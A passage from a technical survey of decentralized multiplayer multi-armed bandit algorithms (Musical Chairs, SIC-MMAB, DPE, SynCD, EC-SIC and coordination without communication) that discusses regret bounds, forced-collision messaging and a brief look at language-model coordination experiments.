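The true wait is even shorter, because the argument combines two worst cases that can't occur together. If only one arm is free, only one agent is unseated, so no other agent can collide with it there. With u unseated agents and u free arms, each unseated agent succeeds in a given round with probability (u/M)(1 − 1/M)^(u−1). This probability is smallest when u = 1, where it equals 1/M, so the average wait is at most M rounds.

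In each round, an unseated agent can cause itself and at most one seated agent to lose their rewards, so this phase adds at most 2eM² to the regret. Rosenski and colleagues state 2e²M² because their proof also covers latecomers who pick arms at random. In the running example, the two bounds are 22 and 59, but the expected loss is 1.7 because two agents collide once on average before they separate.

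Before they can sit down, the agents have to know which arms are the M best. They find out by pulling arms at random for a fixed number of rounds and discarding the rounds in which they collide. Let Δ be the gap between the M-th best arm and the next, and δ the probability of failure that the agents accept. The exploration phase has to last for the larger of

- (16K/Δ²) · ln(4K²/δ) rounds, to separate the good arms from the bad ones, and
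- 50K² · ln(4/δ) rounds, to work out how many agents there are.

With δ = 0.01, these come to about 1,570 and 2,700 rounds in the running example. Two agents that pull the three arms at random lose 0.81 per round, so they lose about 2,190 during exploration. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the first figure would be about 39,300 rounds.

Rosenski and colleagues describe the resulting regret as constant, since the agents lose nothing more once each has settled on a good arm of its own. This holds only with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise, an agent may stay on a bad arm or keep colliding until the end. To bound the expected regret, the agents must set δ to about 1/T, which makes the number of exploration rounds proportional to ln T.

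The long exploration phase is a serious weakness in practice. In Rosenski and colleagues' simulation, six agents played ten arms for 50,000 rounds, and their regret stopped growing once each had settled on its own arm. But they explored for only 3,000 rounds, whereas the theorem would require more than 500,000 for the smallest gap allowed in that experiment, 0.05, even with δ = 0.1.

Besson and Kaufmann followed the theorem in a game with three agents, nine arms, a gap of 0.1 and 123,456 rounds. Musical Chairs did badly because, with δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 119,000 rounds of exploration, or 96% of the game.

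Agents can reduce their loss during exploration by first settling on separate arms. Boursier and Perchet describe a method by Joshi and colleagues in which the agents start by playing Musical Chairs over all K arms, then move from arm to arm in step so that they explore without colliding. In the running example, this reduces the loss from 0.81 to 0.37 per round.

Besson and Kaufmann's MCTopM removes the exploration phase. Each agent keeps a list of the M arms with the highest upper confidence bounds and tries arms from it until it finds one where it doesn't collide with another agent. It then stays on that arm until the arm drops off its list. MCTopM has logarithmic regret and doesn't require knowledge of the gap. In a simulation with 17 agents on 17 arms, where the agents only have to spread out, MCTopM was the only method tested that did not fail badly within 5,000 rounds.

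Musical Chairs can also work without collision sensing. An agent takes an arm as its seat once it receives a positive reward there, because a positive reward rules out a collision. *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* proves a regret bound of order MK ln(KT)/Δ² for an algorithm of this kind. Finding a seat takes longer on poor arms, because an agent alone on the 0.3 arm still gets a zero 70% of the time.

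### How agents can count each other

Most of these methods require the agents to know M, the number of agents. If they underestimate it, they spread out over fewer arms than there are agents, and collisions continue. If they overestimate it, an agent may settle on a bad arm. Either mistake can make regret grow in proportion to T.

Agents with collision sensing can infer M from how often they collide. If everyone picks arms at random, each of the other M − 1 agents avoids a given agent's arm with probability 1 − 1/K. The probability of a collision is therefore

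p = 1 − (1 − 1/K)^(M−1).

With ten arms, p is 10% for two agents, 19% for three and 41% for six. Solving for M gives

M = 1 + ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − 1/K).

An agent that collides in 1,230 of 3,000 rounds estimates p as 0.41. The formula gives 6.01, which the agent rounds to 6.

The estimate has to be accurate enough to round to the right number of agents. This becomes harder as the number of agents grows, because each additional agent raises the collision rate by less than the one before. With ten arms, the rate is 57.0% for nine agents and 61.3% for ten. Rosenski and colleagues' formula gives about 30,000 rounds for this case, with δ = 0.01.

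Joshi and colleagues found a much faster method for agents that have already settled on separate arms. One agent stays on its arm while the others rotate over all K arms in step. Each of the others visits that arm once in K rounds, so the agent that stays collides exactly M − 1 times.

Anandkumar and colleagues instead let agents revise their estimate of the number of agents during play. Each agent starts by assuming it is alone, and raises its estimate by one whenever its collisions on the arms it believes to be best reach a threshold. One collision is enough to rule out being alone. After that, the threshold has to grow faster than ln T, or agents might mistake collisions caused by learning for evidence of another agent. As a result, regret grows slightly faster than ln T.

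### What each method requires

The table compares the main methods. The last three bounds follow a comparison in Boursier and Perchet (2018), in *SIC-MMAB*, and omit constant factors.

| Method | What agents must know | What agents see | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Liu and Zhao) | M | The arm's draw and collisions | Order ln T |
| Random ranks (Anandkumar and colleagues) | M | The arm's draw and their reward | Order ln T |
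| MCTopM (Besson and Kaufmann) | M | The arm's draw and their reward | M³ · (sum of 1/gap² over all pairs of arms) · ln T |
| Musical Chairs (Rosenski and colleagues) | A lower bound on Δ | Collisions and their reward | MK ln T / Δ² |
| Musical Chairs without sensing | M | Their reward only | MK ln T / Δ² |

The only gap in the bounds for Musical Chairs is the one between the good arms and the bad ones. An agent can sit on any good arm, so the agents need to agree on which arms are good but not on their order. In the running example, MK/Δ² is 24, while the corresponding factor for MCTopM is about 850, mostly because of the small gap between the 0.9 and 0.8 arms. The omitted constants could change this comparison, and MCTopM does better in simulations.

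### Finding seats in a continuous space

Chakraborty and colleagues use Musical Chairs for agents that choose points in a continuous space. Their method, in which agents settle in different cells before they search for the peaks, has four steps:

1. **Rough search.** All agents sample the centres of random cells and discard collisions. With ten cells and three agents, an agent gets a usable observation of any given cell in 8.1% of rounds.
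2. **Closer look.** Each agent drops the cells that are clearly too poor, then samples a fine grid of points inside the others to estimate their peaks. If the mean reward changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the peak of a cell of width 0.1 on a line can be up to 0.1 above the centre.
3. **Seating.** The agents play Musical Chairs for the M best cells. The expected time until everyone has a seat is proportional to M.
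4. **Separate learning.** Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm inside its own cell for the rest of the game.

After step 3, no agent's reward depends on what the others do, so the single-agent regret bound applies unchanged in each cell. Agents that started with step 4 and searched the whole space independently would have no such guarantee. They would all move towards the highest peak, collide there, and learn nothing about the rewards, much like agents using selfish UCB.

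The agents must know in advance how many of them there are, where the cell borders are, and a limit on how fast the mean reward can change. They must also act in synchronised rounds. If the M-th best cell is not clearly better than the next, they may not agree on which cells to compete for. Chakraborty and colleagues handle that case with an additional assumption about a public schedule.

### Language models that choose at the same time

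Two experiments test whether language models can break symmetry. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers problem, in which five agents sit around a table with five forks and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If everyone grabs the left fork at once, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously and without messages, the share of games that ended in deadlock was 25% for GPT-5.2, 55% for Claude Opus 4.5, 70% for Grok 4.1, 77% for Llama 4 Maverick and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for random moves. (With 20 to 30 games per model, the difference between GPT-5.2 and random play could be chance.) Gemini's rate fell to zero when the prompt told agents to wait at random before grabbing, or gave odd- and even-numbered agents different forks to take first. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026)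 studies simulated robots that want the same destination. Each robot asked its own copy of a model which of them should have it. Over 8,511 conflicts and seven models, the share in which all copies named the same robot at the first attempt ranged from 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0% for Gemma 4 12B. Thinking alike causes deadlock at the table, but it helps the robots because their numbers serve as ranks, and agreeing on a number settles who goes where. Neither experiment tests the learning of arm means, since the models know from the start what a fork or a destination is worth.

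## Using collisions to send messages

In the methods above, a collision only warns two agents that they have not yet spread out. Boursier and Perchet, in *SIC-MMAB*, used collisions to send data. Suppose two agents have agreed that agent 1 will send a bit to agent 2 in a certain round. Agent 2 stays on its own arm, and agent 1 has two options:

- To send a 1, it pulls agent 2's arm, and they collide.
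- To send a 0, it stays on its own arm, and they don't.

With collision sensing, agent 1 can send agent 2 one bit per round by colliding with it for a 1 and staying on its own arm for a 0. If the agents' own arms are the 0.9 and 0.8 arms of the running example, sending a 0 loses no reward, and sending a 1 loses 1.7 because the collision wipes out both rewards. To send the number 6, which is 110 in binary, agent 1 starts with the lowest digit. It stays on its own arm for one round and then joins agent 2 for two rounds, for a total loss of 3.4.

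The agents need ranks to determine whose turn it is to send and to whom. They also need a common clock, because an agent that is one round out of sync reads the wrong bits.

### SIC-MMAB: all agents exchange their data

Agents that run SIC-MMAB know K and T but not M. They first play Musical Chairs over all K arms for about K ln T rounds, after which each almost certainly has an arm of its own. They then move between arms in a fixed pattern for 2K rounds. The agents that hold arms j and k collide exactly once, j + k rounds into the pattern. From its collisions, each agent works out how many others there are and how many of them hold lower-numbered arms, which determines its rank. If three agents hold arms 5, 7 and 2, their ranks are 2, 3 and 1.

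The agents then alternate between exploring and exchanging data. In phase p, counting from 0, they rotate over the arms still in question without colliding, and each agent pulls each of these arms 2^p times. Every agent then sends every other agent its total reward so far from each arm. All agents know how many pulls each total covers, so they can compute the mean. By the end of phase p, an agent has pulled each of these arms 2^(p+1) − 1 times, so each total fits into p + 1 bits. If a total is not a whole number, the agent rounds it up or down at random, with probabilities that leave the expected value unchanged. For example, 5.3 becomes 6 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.7.

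After the exchange, all agents have the same numbers, so they can draw the same conclusions. Suppose M agents are still exploring K arms. They reject an arm once at least M other arms are clearly better, and accept it once at least K − M other arms are clearly worse. "Clearly" means the two arms' confidence intervals don't overlap. Each accepted arm goes to one agent, chosen by rank, which pulls it for the rest of the game. The other agents continue with the remaining arms.

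In the running example, suppose that T is one million rounds and the sample means equal the true means. For 0/1 rewards, the margin of error is √(2 ln T / s) after s pulls by the whole group. The agents can separate the 0.8 arm from the 0.3 arm once the margin is down to 0.25, which takes 442 pulls of each. They have enough data after eight phases, which include 765 rounds of exploration and 216 rounds of messages. Exploration adds about 280 to their regret, and messages add at most 367. The lower bound on regret for agents under a central controller, 0.86 ln T, is about 12.

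Boursier and Perchet prove that regret is at most of order

sum over bad arms of ln T / (μ_(M) − μ_k) + KM ln T + KM³ · (ln(ln T / Δ²))²,

where Δ is the gap between the M-th best arm and the next. The first term is the cost of exploration and has the same order as the controller's lower bound. The second comes from initialisation. The third is the cost of messages, and it grows more slowly than ln T because there are only about log₂(ln T / Δ²) phases and messages get just one bit longer from one phase to the next.

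The factor M³ arises because about M² pairs of agents take turns communicating, and up to M agents lose reward during each turn. With 100 agents, M³ is a million, while ln T is only about 14 for a game of a million rounds. Boursier and Perchet acknowledge that messages can be the largest source of lost reward in a big network, even though their effect is negligible as T goes to infinity.

### DPE: one agent explores and rarely speaks

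*An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* reduces the regret from both initialisation and messages to a constant. Its algorithm, decentralized parsimonious exploration (DPE), also appears in a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, and later work calls it DPE1.

Initialisation is expensive in SIC-MMAB because the agents can't tell whether everyone has found a seat. They have to keep playing Musical Chairs until they can be almost sure, and that takes longer if T is larger. In DPE, they can check. The agents reserve one arm as a flag and look for seats on the others, in blocks of K + 1 rounds:

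1. In the first round of a block, every agent without a seat tries a random arm and keeps it if there is no collision. Seated agents pull their own arms.
2. In the other K rounds, any agent that is still without a seat pulls the flag arm. Each seated agent visits the flag arm once, in a round that depends on its seat, and otherwise stays on its own arm.
3. If a seated agent collides on the flag arm, it knows that someone is still looking, and all agents start another block. If there are no collisions, everyone knows that the search is over.

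This search takes at most M(K − 1)(K + 1)/(K − M) rounds on average, which is 16 in the running example. (The exact average there is eight, since two agents choosing between two seats need two blocks on average.) The agents then get ranks from a fixed pattern of moves, much as in SIC-MMAB, and the agent ranked first becomes the leader.

The leader keeps a list of the M arms with the highest sample means, and all agents rotate through it. On its turn to play the weakest arm in the list, the leader sometimes tries an arm outside the list instead. As in DPE2, the version for the sharing setting, the leader tries only outside arms whose upper confidence bound exceeds the weakest arm's sample mean, and it uses only its own observations, so the followers never have to send anything. The leader sends a message only when the list changes.

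A message takes M + K + 1 rounds, or six in the running example. Suppose the 0.8 arm had an unlucky start, so that the list contains the 0.9 and 0.3 arms, and the leader now finds that the 0.8 arm is better than the 0.3 arm. With one follower, six rounds are enough to announce a message, name the arm to drop and name the arm to add:

| Round | Follower pulls | Leader pulls | Collision | What the follower learns | Regret |
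|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | A message is starting | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | No | Keep the 0.9 arm | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | Drop the 0.3 arm | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | No | The new arm is not the 0.9 arm | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | Add the 0.8 arm | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | No | The new arm is not the 0.3 arm | 0.6 |

The two agents never pull the same arm between messages, so the follower can't mistake the first collision for anything but the start of a message. Sending the message loses the agents 6.2 in reward. With the wrong list, they would lose at least 0.5 per round, so 13 rounds after the message begins, they have lost less than they would have without it.

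The leader's list can change many times in the early rounds, but the expected number of changes over the whole game is finite, for two reasons. First, large errors quickly become rare. The list can be wrong only while some arm's sample mean is off by at least Δ/2. After n pulls of an arm, the probability of such an error is at most 2e^(−nΔ²/2). These bounds form a geometric series, so their sum is finite however long the game lasts. With a gap of Δ = 0.5, an arm's sample mean is that far off at most about 15 times on average, counting once after each pull.

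The other reason is that errors don't persist, even though arms outside the list get few pulls. If a good arm is missing from the list, a bad arm has taken its place. The agents pull that bad arm regularly, so the leader soon has an accurate estimate of it. The missing arm's upper confidence bound is almost always above its true mean, and therefore above the sample mean of the weakest arm on the list, so the leader keeps trying the missing arm until its estimate recovers.

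Because the expected number of messages is finite and each message has a fixed length, the regret from communication does not grow with T. The regret from initialisation does not grow with T either. Only the regret from the leader's own exploration grows, and it matches the controller's lower bound, including the constant.

The number of list changes is finite but can be large. In their survey, Boursier and Perchet show that it is at most of order K^(3/2)·M²/Δ². Ignoring constants, this bound is 83 in the running example, where the gap is 0.5, but about 208,000 if the gap is 0.01. When the gap is small, the guarantee of optimality therefore applies only to very long games.

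### The dispute over the lower bound

Before SIC-MMAB, researchers believed that such low regret was impossible without a controller. Liu and Zhao had proved a lower bound that was higher than the controller's, and Besson and Kaufmann raised it further. According to their theorem, every agent has to rule out every bad arm by itself, which takes ln T / kl(μ_k, μ_(M)) pulls per agent. The group's regret is then M times the controller's lower bound, and they described the factor M as the "price of decentralized learning". For the running example, the three bounds are:

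- 0.86 ln T for a central controller
- 1.34 ln T for separate agents, according to Liu and Zhao
- 1.72 ln T for separate agents, according to Besson and Kaufmann

Besson and Kaufmann suspected that their bound was too low, because they had assumed that collisions add no regret, and no known algorithm had been shown to keep the number of collisions below order ln T.

SIC-MMAB meets the conditions of both theorems, but its regret can be lower than they allow when there are many agents and the gaps are small. The exploration term in its regret bound lacks the factor M but contains an unspecified constant, so for two agents the bound neither supports nor contradicts that factor. DPE attains the controller's bound exactly, so it contradicts the factor M for two or more agents. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine learning conference that published SIC-MMAB, called its theoretical results important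 because they contradicted two known lower bounds.

Boursier and Perchet found the errors. Liu and Zhao had considered "the best case that they do not collide", but this is the best case only if a collision is a pure loss. If a collision also carries information, agents may do better in the long run by colliding.

Besson and Kaufmann's mistake was in one step of a proof that compares two worlds, much like the proof of the Lai–Robbins bound. The 0.3 arm is bad in one world and has a mean just above 0.8 in the other. They assumed that an agent can tell these worlds apart only by the rewards it receives from that arm, and so set the evidence from collisions to zero. But other agents also pull the arm, and what they find affects which arms they pull later. The pattern of collisions therefore differs between the two worlds and gives the agent further evidence.

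According to Boursier and Perchet's survey, Besson and Kaufmann showed in 2019 that the factor M remains correct for the smaller class of algorithms in which agents make no use of collisions. Each agent then learns only from its own rewards, so M agents have to collect the same evidence M times.

### SynCD: equal losses for all agents

DPE is optimal for the group, but the leader does all the exploring and so is the only agent that loses reward to it. In SIC-MMAB, once the agents have divided up the good arms, each agent stays on its own arm for the rest of the game, so an agent on one of the weaker good arms keeps falling further behind the average of the good arms.

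*Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* compares agents with this average and presents an algorithm, SynCD, whose largest individual regret is of order (K/M) ln T, while the paper gives K ln T for DPE. SynCD's agents share the exploration and the good arms equally by rotating over the arms they have accepted and those still in question. After the search ends, they keep rotating over the good arms.

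SynCD also has shorter messages than SIC-MMAB:

- **Fewer exchanges.** The agents exchange data only when the confidence radius of an arm has shrunk by a factor β since the last exchange. For β = 4, that means the number of pulls has grown sixteenfold. (The pseudocode tests whether the new radius is at most β times the old one, which is always true for β > 1. The intended test must be division by β.)
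- **Differences only.** An agent sends the change in its rounded mean since the last exchange, a technique taken from earlier work such as BEACON, an algorithm for agents that value arms differently. Most changes are small, so the agent also leaves out the leading zeros and sends 110 instead of 000110.
- **A mark for the end.** Messages now vary in length, so the receiver has to know when one is over. Every second round is reserved for this, and a collision in such a round ends the message.

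Communication adds regret of order M³ · (K ln(1/Δ_min) + ln ln T), where Δ_min is the smallest relevant gap. The ln ln T term comes from the first exchange, which takes place after about ln T pulls. The agents must then send a full mean, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of pulls. Later exchanges need only a constant number of bits. In practice ln ln T is effectively constant too, but the factor M³ remains.

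The regret guarantee has the right order but a large constant. With β = 4, the leading term is 3,072 ln T / Δ_k for each bad arm, or about 6,100 ln T in the running example. Values of β closer to 1 reduce the constant to about 96 but require more frequent exchanges.

The paper compares the three algorithms in a simulation with five agents, ten arms and 50,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs. SynCD had the lowest individual regret. DPE had the lowest group regret and the lowest communication cost, with SynCD second and SIC-MMAB last on both measures.

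This simulation is a weak test of how well the algorithms learn. The ten means were evenly spaced between 0.89 and 0.90, so neighbouring arms differed by only 0.0011. Telling such arms apart takes hundreds of thousands of pulls each, and the five agents had 25,000 pulls per arm between them. The choice of arms also hardly affects regret, since agents that rotated over all ten arms without learning anything would have a group regret of only about 700. Differences larger than that must come from initialisation and messages. In a further experiment that varied the gap, SynCD again had the lowest individual regret.

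All the algorithms so far require every agent to act in every round. An extension of SynCD relaxes this slightly by letting agent m be active once every θ_m rounds. The pattern of active agents then repeats with a period equal to the least common multiple of the agents' periods. The agents treat each position in this cycle as a separate bandit problem with a fixed group of agents. They exchange data through forced collisions in rounds when all of them are active. Such rounds can be rare. For example, three agents with periods of 7, 11 and 13 are all active together only once in 1,001 rounds.

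The agents also have more to learn in this setting. If one agent of the running example is active in every round and the other in every second round, the first is alone half the time. When alone, it should pull the 0.9 arm, so the agents have to tell that arm apart from the 0.8 arm, which they don't need to do when both are always active. The extension has logarithmic regret, but its upper bound exceeds the paper's lower bound by a factor that depends on the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest. The lower bound is only reliable as an order of growth, because for a single agent and 0/1 rewards it comes to 1/Δ_k times ln T for each worse arm, and KL-UCB's regret is at most half of that.

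### Sending bits without collision sensing

Without collision sensing, an agent needs about ln T / μ rounds to recognise a collision, so the sender has to repeat each bit that many times. If the sender stays away, the receiver gets a zero in every one of these rounds with probability (1 − μ)^(ln T / μ), which is at most 1/T. In a game of a million rounds, one bit takes 16 rounds on the 0.9 arm, 47 on the 0.3 arm and 1,382 on an arm with a mean of 0.01.

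The regret from sending messages is therefore no longer negligible. Boursier and Perchet tried two ways of adapting SIC-MMAB. If agents send the same data as before, messages add regret of order ln T · (ln ln T)², which is more than the regret from exploration for large T. In the second version, SIC-MMAB2, agents announce only which arms they have accepted or rejected. Regret is then logarithmic, but it again includes the factor M because each agent has to collect its own evidence.

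Shi and colleagues found a way to send the data itself at a cost of order ln T. They noticed that the agents face a standard problem from information theory. A 1 always arrives correctly, because a collision always gives a zero. A 0 arrives as a 1 if the receiver's arm happens to give a zero. Engineers call this a Z-channel and know how much information it can carry. If q is the probability that a 0 arrives as a 1, the capacity is

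log₂(1 + (1 − q) · q^(q/(1−q))) bits per round,

which is 0.76 on the 0.9 arm and 0.18 on the 0.3 arm. The agents protect a whole message with an error-correcting code instead of repeating every bit separately. The number of rounds needed for the message is then the larger of two quantities, one proportional to its length and the other to ln T. For long games, a ten-bit message takes about as long as a single bit.

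The resulting algorithm, EC-SIC, also sends fewer messages, each of a fixed length. Each exploration phase is longer than in SIC-MMAB by a factor of ln T, so the number of phases no longer grows with T. One agent collects the sample means and tells the others which arms to accept or reject. The means only have to be accurate enough to separate good arms from bad ones. A typical setting requires four bits if the gap between them is 0.5 and ten bits if it is 0.01.

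EC-SIC requires the agents to know both this gap and a positive lower bound on the mean of the worst arm. The gap determines how many bits to send, and the lower bound determines how strong the code must be. If the agents overestimate the worst mean, the code is too weak, and a receiver may mistake a run of bad draws for a message. It then disagrees with the others about which arms remain, and the agents lose synchronization.

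### Agreeing on a good arm first

The version of Musical Chairs in *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* needs no messages, but its regret grows with the square of 1/Δ, while the regret from exploring with pooled data grows only with 1/Δ for each bad arm. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* keeps the lower regret and removes the need to know anything about the means. Its main idea is to send all messages on a single arm known to be good.

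The difficulty is that the agents have to choose this arm before they can communicate. They do so in phases, with a standard that starts high and halves each time:

1. In phase p, every agent pulls arms at random and computes its average reward from each, counting collisions as zeros. It approves an arm if the average is at least 2^(1−p).
2. The agents then vote on each arm in turn. Those that approve of the arm keep pulling arms at random. Those that don't approve stay on the arm under vote for the whole period.
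3. If an agent that approves of the arm gets a positive reward from it during the vote, it considers the arm elected. If no arm wins, the agents begin the next phase.

Any agent can veto an arm by occupying it all the time, so every other agent that tries it collides and gets a reward of zero. If all agents approve the arm, each of them will almost certainly receive at least one positive reward. The agents therefore elect the same arm and stop at the same time, with high probability.

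In the running example, two agents that choose among three arms at random avoid each other two-thirds of the time, so the arms' average rewards are about 0.6, 0.53 and 0.2. The standard is 1 in the first phase, which no arm meets, and 0.5 in the second, which the 0.9 and 0.8 arms both meet. The 0.8 arm only just meets it, so one agent may veto that arm, but the 0.9 arm should be safe. In general, the elected arm's mean is at least one-eighth of the best arm's.

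The agents also use the elected arm to obtain ranks. They divide time into blocks of K rounds. In each block, every agent that doesn't yet have a round of its own picks one at random, pulls the elected arm in that round and pulls other arms in the remaining rounds. If it gets a positive reward from the elected arm, it was alone, and it keeps that round as its seat. The agents don't run Musical Chairs over all K arms because that would be slow if some arms rarely gave a reward.

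From then on, the agents send every bit over the elected arm. If that arm's mean is μ, a bit takes about ln T / μ rounds, and an agent loses at most μ_(1) per round. Since μ is at least μ_(1)/8, each agent loses at most about 8 ln T per bit, whether the arms' means are high or low.

The table compares the algorithms that send messages without sensing. S is the sum of 1/(μ_(M) − μ_k) over the bad arms, μ_(K) is the mean of the worst arm, and E measures how quickly errors disappear as the code gets longer. The entries in the last two columns are orders of growth and must be multiplied by ln T.

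| Algorithm | What agents must know besides K and T | Exploration | Initialisation and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC-MMAB2 | A lower bound on μ_(K) | M · S | K²M / μ_(K) |
| EC-SIC | A lower bound on μ_(K), and Δ | S | KM / μ_(K) + KM² ln(1/Δ) / E |
| Elected arm | Nothing | S | K²M + KM² (ln(1/Δ))² |

If the worst arm in the running example had a mean of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the last column would be 1,800 for SIC-MMAB2 and about 19 for the elected arm, ignoring constants. So even an arm that no player wants to use slows down SIC-MMAB2.

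Messages still add a lot of regret. In the original running example, S is 2 and the other terms in the bound for the algorithm with an elected arm come to about 24, so exploration is a small part of the bound. It is unknown whether agents without sensing can reach the controller's lower bound.

### Objections and replies

Boursier and Perchet, who introduced forced collisions, are also their strongest critics. They describe SIC-MMAB as "hacking" the standard model. The agents can exchange messages only because they all start in the same round and know it, an assumption Boursier and Perchet call unrealistic because radios don't all begin to transmit at once. In their view, a model with a common start in effect allows communication, so researchers who want to study agents that can't communicate should drop that assumption.

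The same paper proposes DYN-MMAB, an algorithm for agents that join at different times, don't know when the others joined, and can't sense collisions. Each agent pulls arms at random until it knows which free arm is best, then tries to take it. While several agents explore at random, collisions reduce the average reward of all free arms by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. If another agent has settled on an arm, the explorer gets only zero rewards from it. After enough zeros in a row, the explorer marks the arm as taken.

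Regret is still logarithmic, at most of order MK ln T / Δ̄² + M²K ln T / μ_(M), where Δ̄ is the smallest gap between neighbouring arms among the M + 1 best. In the running example, Δ̄ is 0.1 and the bound is about 600 ln T before constants. The bound depends on the square of the gap, and the agents have to learn the order of the good arms, as in the methods without messages. DYN-MMAB also assumes that agents never leave.

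In their survey, Boursier and Perchet add that the regret from sending messages is small as a function of T but grows quickly with M, K and 1/Δ, all of which can be large in a radio network. They conclude that if algorithms with excellent guarantees perform badly in practice, the model is probably too simple.

One possible reply is that some groups do have a common clock. SynCD is meant for teams of similar devices, such as cooperating robots, and a designer who controls them all can start them together. Its extension to periodic activity also lets agents be inactive in some rounds, although they still need a fixed timetable. Research on forced collisions has continued to assume a common clock, including work by Bubeck and colleagues on rewards set by an adversary.

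Trinh and Combes (2021) drew the opposite conclusion in *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits* and dropped messages. They returned to selfish UCB, in which agents with identical records can collide forever, and added a small random number to every index. This number has a standard deviation of 1/t in round t, so it matters only when two arms have almost equal indices. For a single agent, the rule still attains the Lai–Robbins bound.

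In a game with two agents, two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.1, and 10,000 rounds, the original rule failed in almost 200 of 500 runs. With the random numbers, regret never exceeded 1,000. Trinh and Combes also compared their rule with SIC-MMAB2 and EC-SIC over two million rounds, and gave those algorithms the exact values of the means and gaps they need. Their own rule had lower regret in almost every case. With five agents and ten arms whose means lay between 0.1 and 0.2, its regret was 200 times smaller than EC-SIC's. In another case, the worst arm had a mean of 0.01, and SIC-MMAB2's first exploration phase would have lasted more than 20 million rounds, ten times as long as the game.

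The exception was a game in which all arms had the same mean, so agents only had to spread out, and the random rule had no advantage. Trinh and Combes conjecture that the rule's regret is logarithmic, but they could not prove any bound for more than one agent.

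## Coordinating with neither messages nor collisions

An agent can receive a message through a collision only if the collision changes what it observes. *The Pareto Frontier of Instance-Dependent Guarantees in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Liu and Sellke, 2022) studies a version of the collision setting that rules this out. Colliding agents get no reward, but each still sees an ordinary draw from its arm, so they cannot detect the collision. The agents can agree on a plan and on ranks before play but cannot communicate afterwards. Liu and Sellke study this version because they argue that algorithms with forced collisions largely destroy the decentralization that motivated the problem.

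### Why ranks fail when two arms are close

*Coordination without communication* (Bubeck and Budzinski, 2020) starts from a simple plan for two ranked agents. Both explore all the arms for a while. Then agent 1 commits to the arm it believes is best, and agent 2 to the arm it believes is second best.

Suppose two agents face arms with means 0.81, 0.80 and 0.3. After 1,000 pulls of each arm, each agent has about a 29% chance of ranking the top two in the wrong order. If exactly one agent does, which happens about 41% of the time, both commit to the same arm and together lose 1.61 in expected reward in every remaining round. After 10,000 pulls of each arm, the chance of this mismatch is still about 7%. If the top two arms are equally good, the chance stays at 50% however long the agents explore.

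A lone agent that confuses the same two arms loses only the gap between them, Δ = 0.01, per round. Telling the arms apart takes roughly 1/Δ² rounds, so the agent loses about 1/Δ in total, or 100. Colliding agents lose their whole reward each round, so over the same period they can lose about 1/Δ², or 10,000. With a gap of 1/√T, the loss from collisions can be of order T.

A rule for ties works when the top two arms are nearly equal, but it can fail when the gap between them is close to the threshold for a tie. Suppose the agents treat the arms as tied if their sample means differ by less than 0.1. In a tie, agent 1 takes the lower-numbered arm and agent 2 the higher-numbered one. In the running example, the gap is exactly 0.1. Let the 0.8 arm be arm 1 and the 0.9 arm be arm 2. If agent 1 measures a gap of 0.11 and agent 2 measures 0.09, agent 1 takes arm 2 as the clear winner, while agent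 2 sees a tie and also takes arm 2. If the measurements are reversed, agent 1 sees a tie and takes arm 1, and agent 2 also takes arm 1 because it ranks second.

Any fixed threshold has this problem for some set of means. Bubeck and Budzinski therefore have both agents use the same threshold, drawn before play from shared randomness. The agents then risk a collision only if the true gap lies within their estimation error of the threshold. With the best choice of exploration time, this simple fix gives regret of order T^(4/5), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(4/5) is about 63,000, while √T is 1,000.

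### When the gap is fixed and the game is long

If the gap stays fixed while T grows, agents can ignore collisions with little extra regret. Boursier and Perchet (2020) show this in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* with Alternate Exploration, a version of DPE without a leader. It assumes that agents know M and have ranks. As in DPE, they rotate through the M arms with the highest sample means, but each agent keeps its own list and does its own exploring. When an agent reaches the weakest arm on its list, it flips a coin to decide whether to try an arm outside the list that might still be better. Agents with the same list never collide on its arms, because their starting positions depend on their ranks.

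The leading term of the regret is M times the controller's lower bound, or 1.72 ln T in the running example. No algorithm that ignores collisions can have a smaller leading term.

The agents collide only while some of them have a wrong list or poor estimates. The expected number of rounds each agent spends in that state is at most about 8MK²(6K + 1/δ²), where δ is half the smallest gap between neighbouring arms. The gap between two good arms matters here because agents that disagree about the weakest arm on the list may explore the same bad arm at once.

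This bound does not depend on T, so it becomes negligible as T grows, but it can be very large. In the running example it is about 60,000 rounds per agent, while the exploration term is only 24 after a million rounds. If the smallest gap were 0.01, the bound would be almost six million. Ignoring constants, a 1/Δ² term is larger than a ln T / Δ term until ln T reaches 1/Δ, which takes e^100 rounds when the gap is 0.01. Boursier and Perchet acknowledge in their survey that the algorithm has considerable regret when the gap is close to zero.

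### A map from estimates to arms

Bubeck and Budzinski wanted a guarantee that holds for all gaps. They first solved a simplified problem with two agents and three arms, in which each agent sees its own independent draw from every arm in every round. The agents don't need to explore in this setting, but they still have to coordinate using slightly different estimates.

An agent's three estimates are the coordinates of a point in a cube. The estimates are equal along the cube's main diagonal. Around this diagonal, the cube divides into three 120-degree sectors, one for each pair of arms that could be the best two. A strategy assigns each agent an arm to pull at each point. The two agents have different points, but these are close together.

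The difficulty appears on a walk around the diagonal. Write (2, 1) if agent 1 pulls arm 2 and agent 2 pulls arm 1.

- Start with (2, 1) in the sector where arms 1 and 2 are best.
- In the next sector, arms 1 and 3 are best. Agent 2 has to stay on arm 1, or the agents could collide there when their estimates fall on different sides of the border. The agents therefore play (3, 1).
- In the third sector, arms 2 and 3 are best. Now agent 1 has to stay on arm 3, so they play (3, 2).
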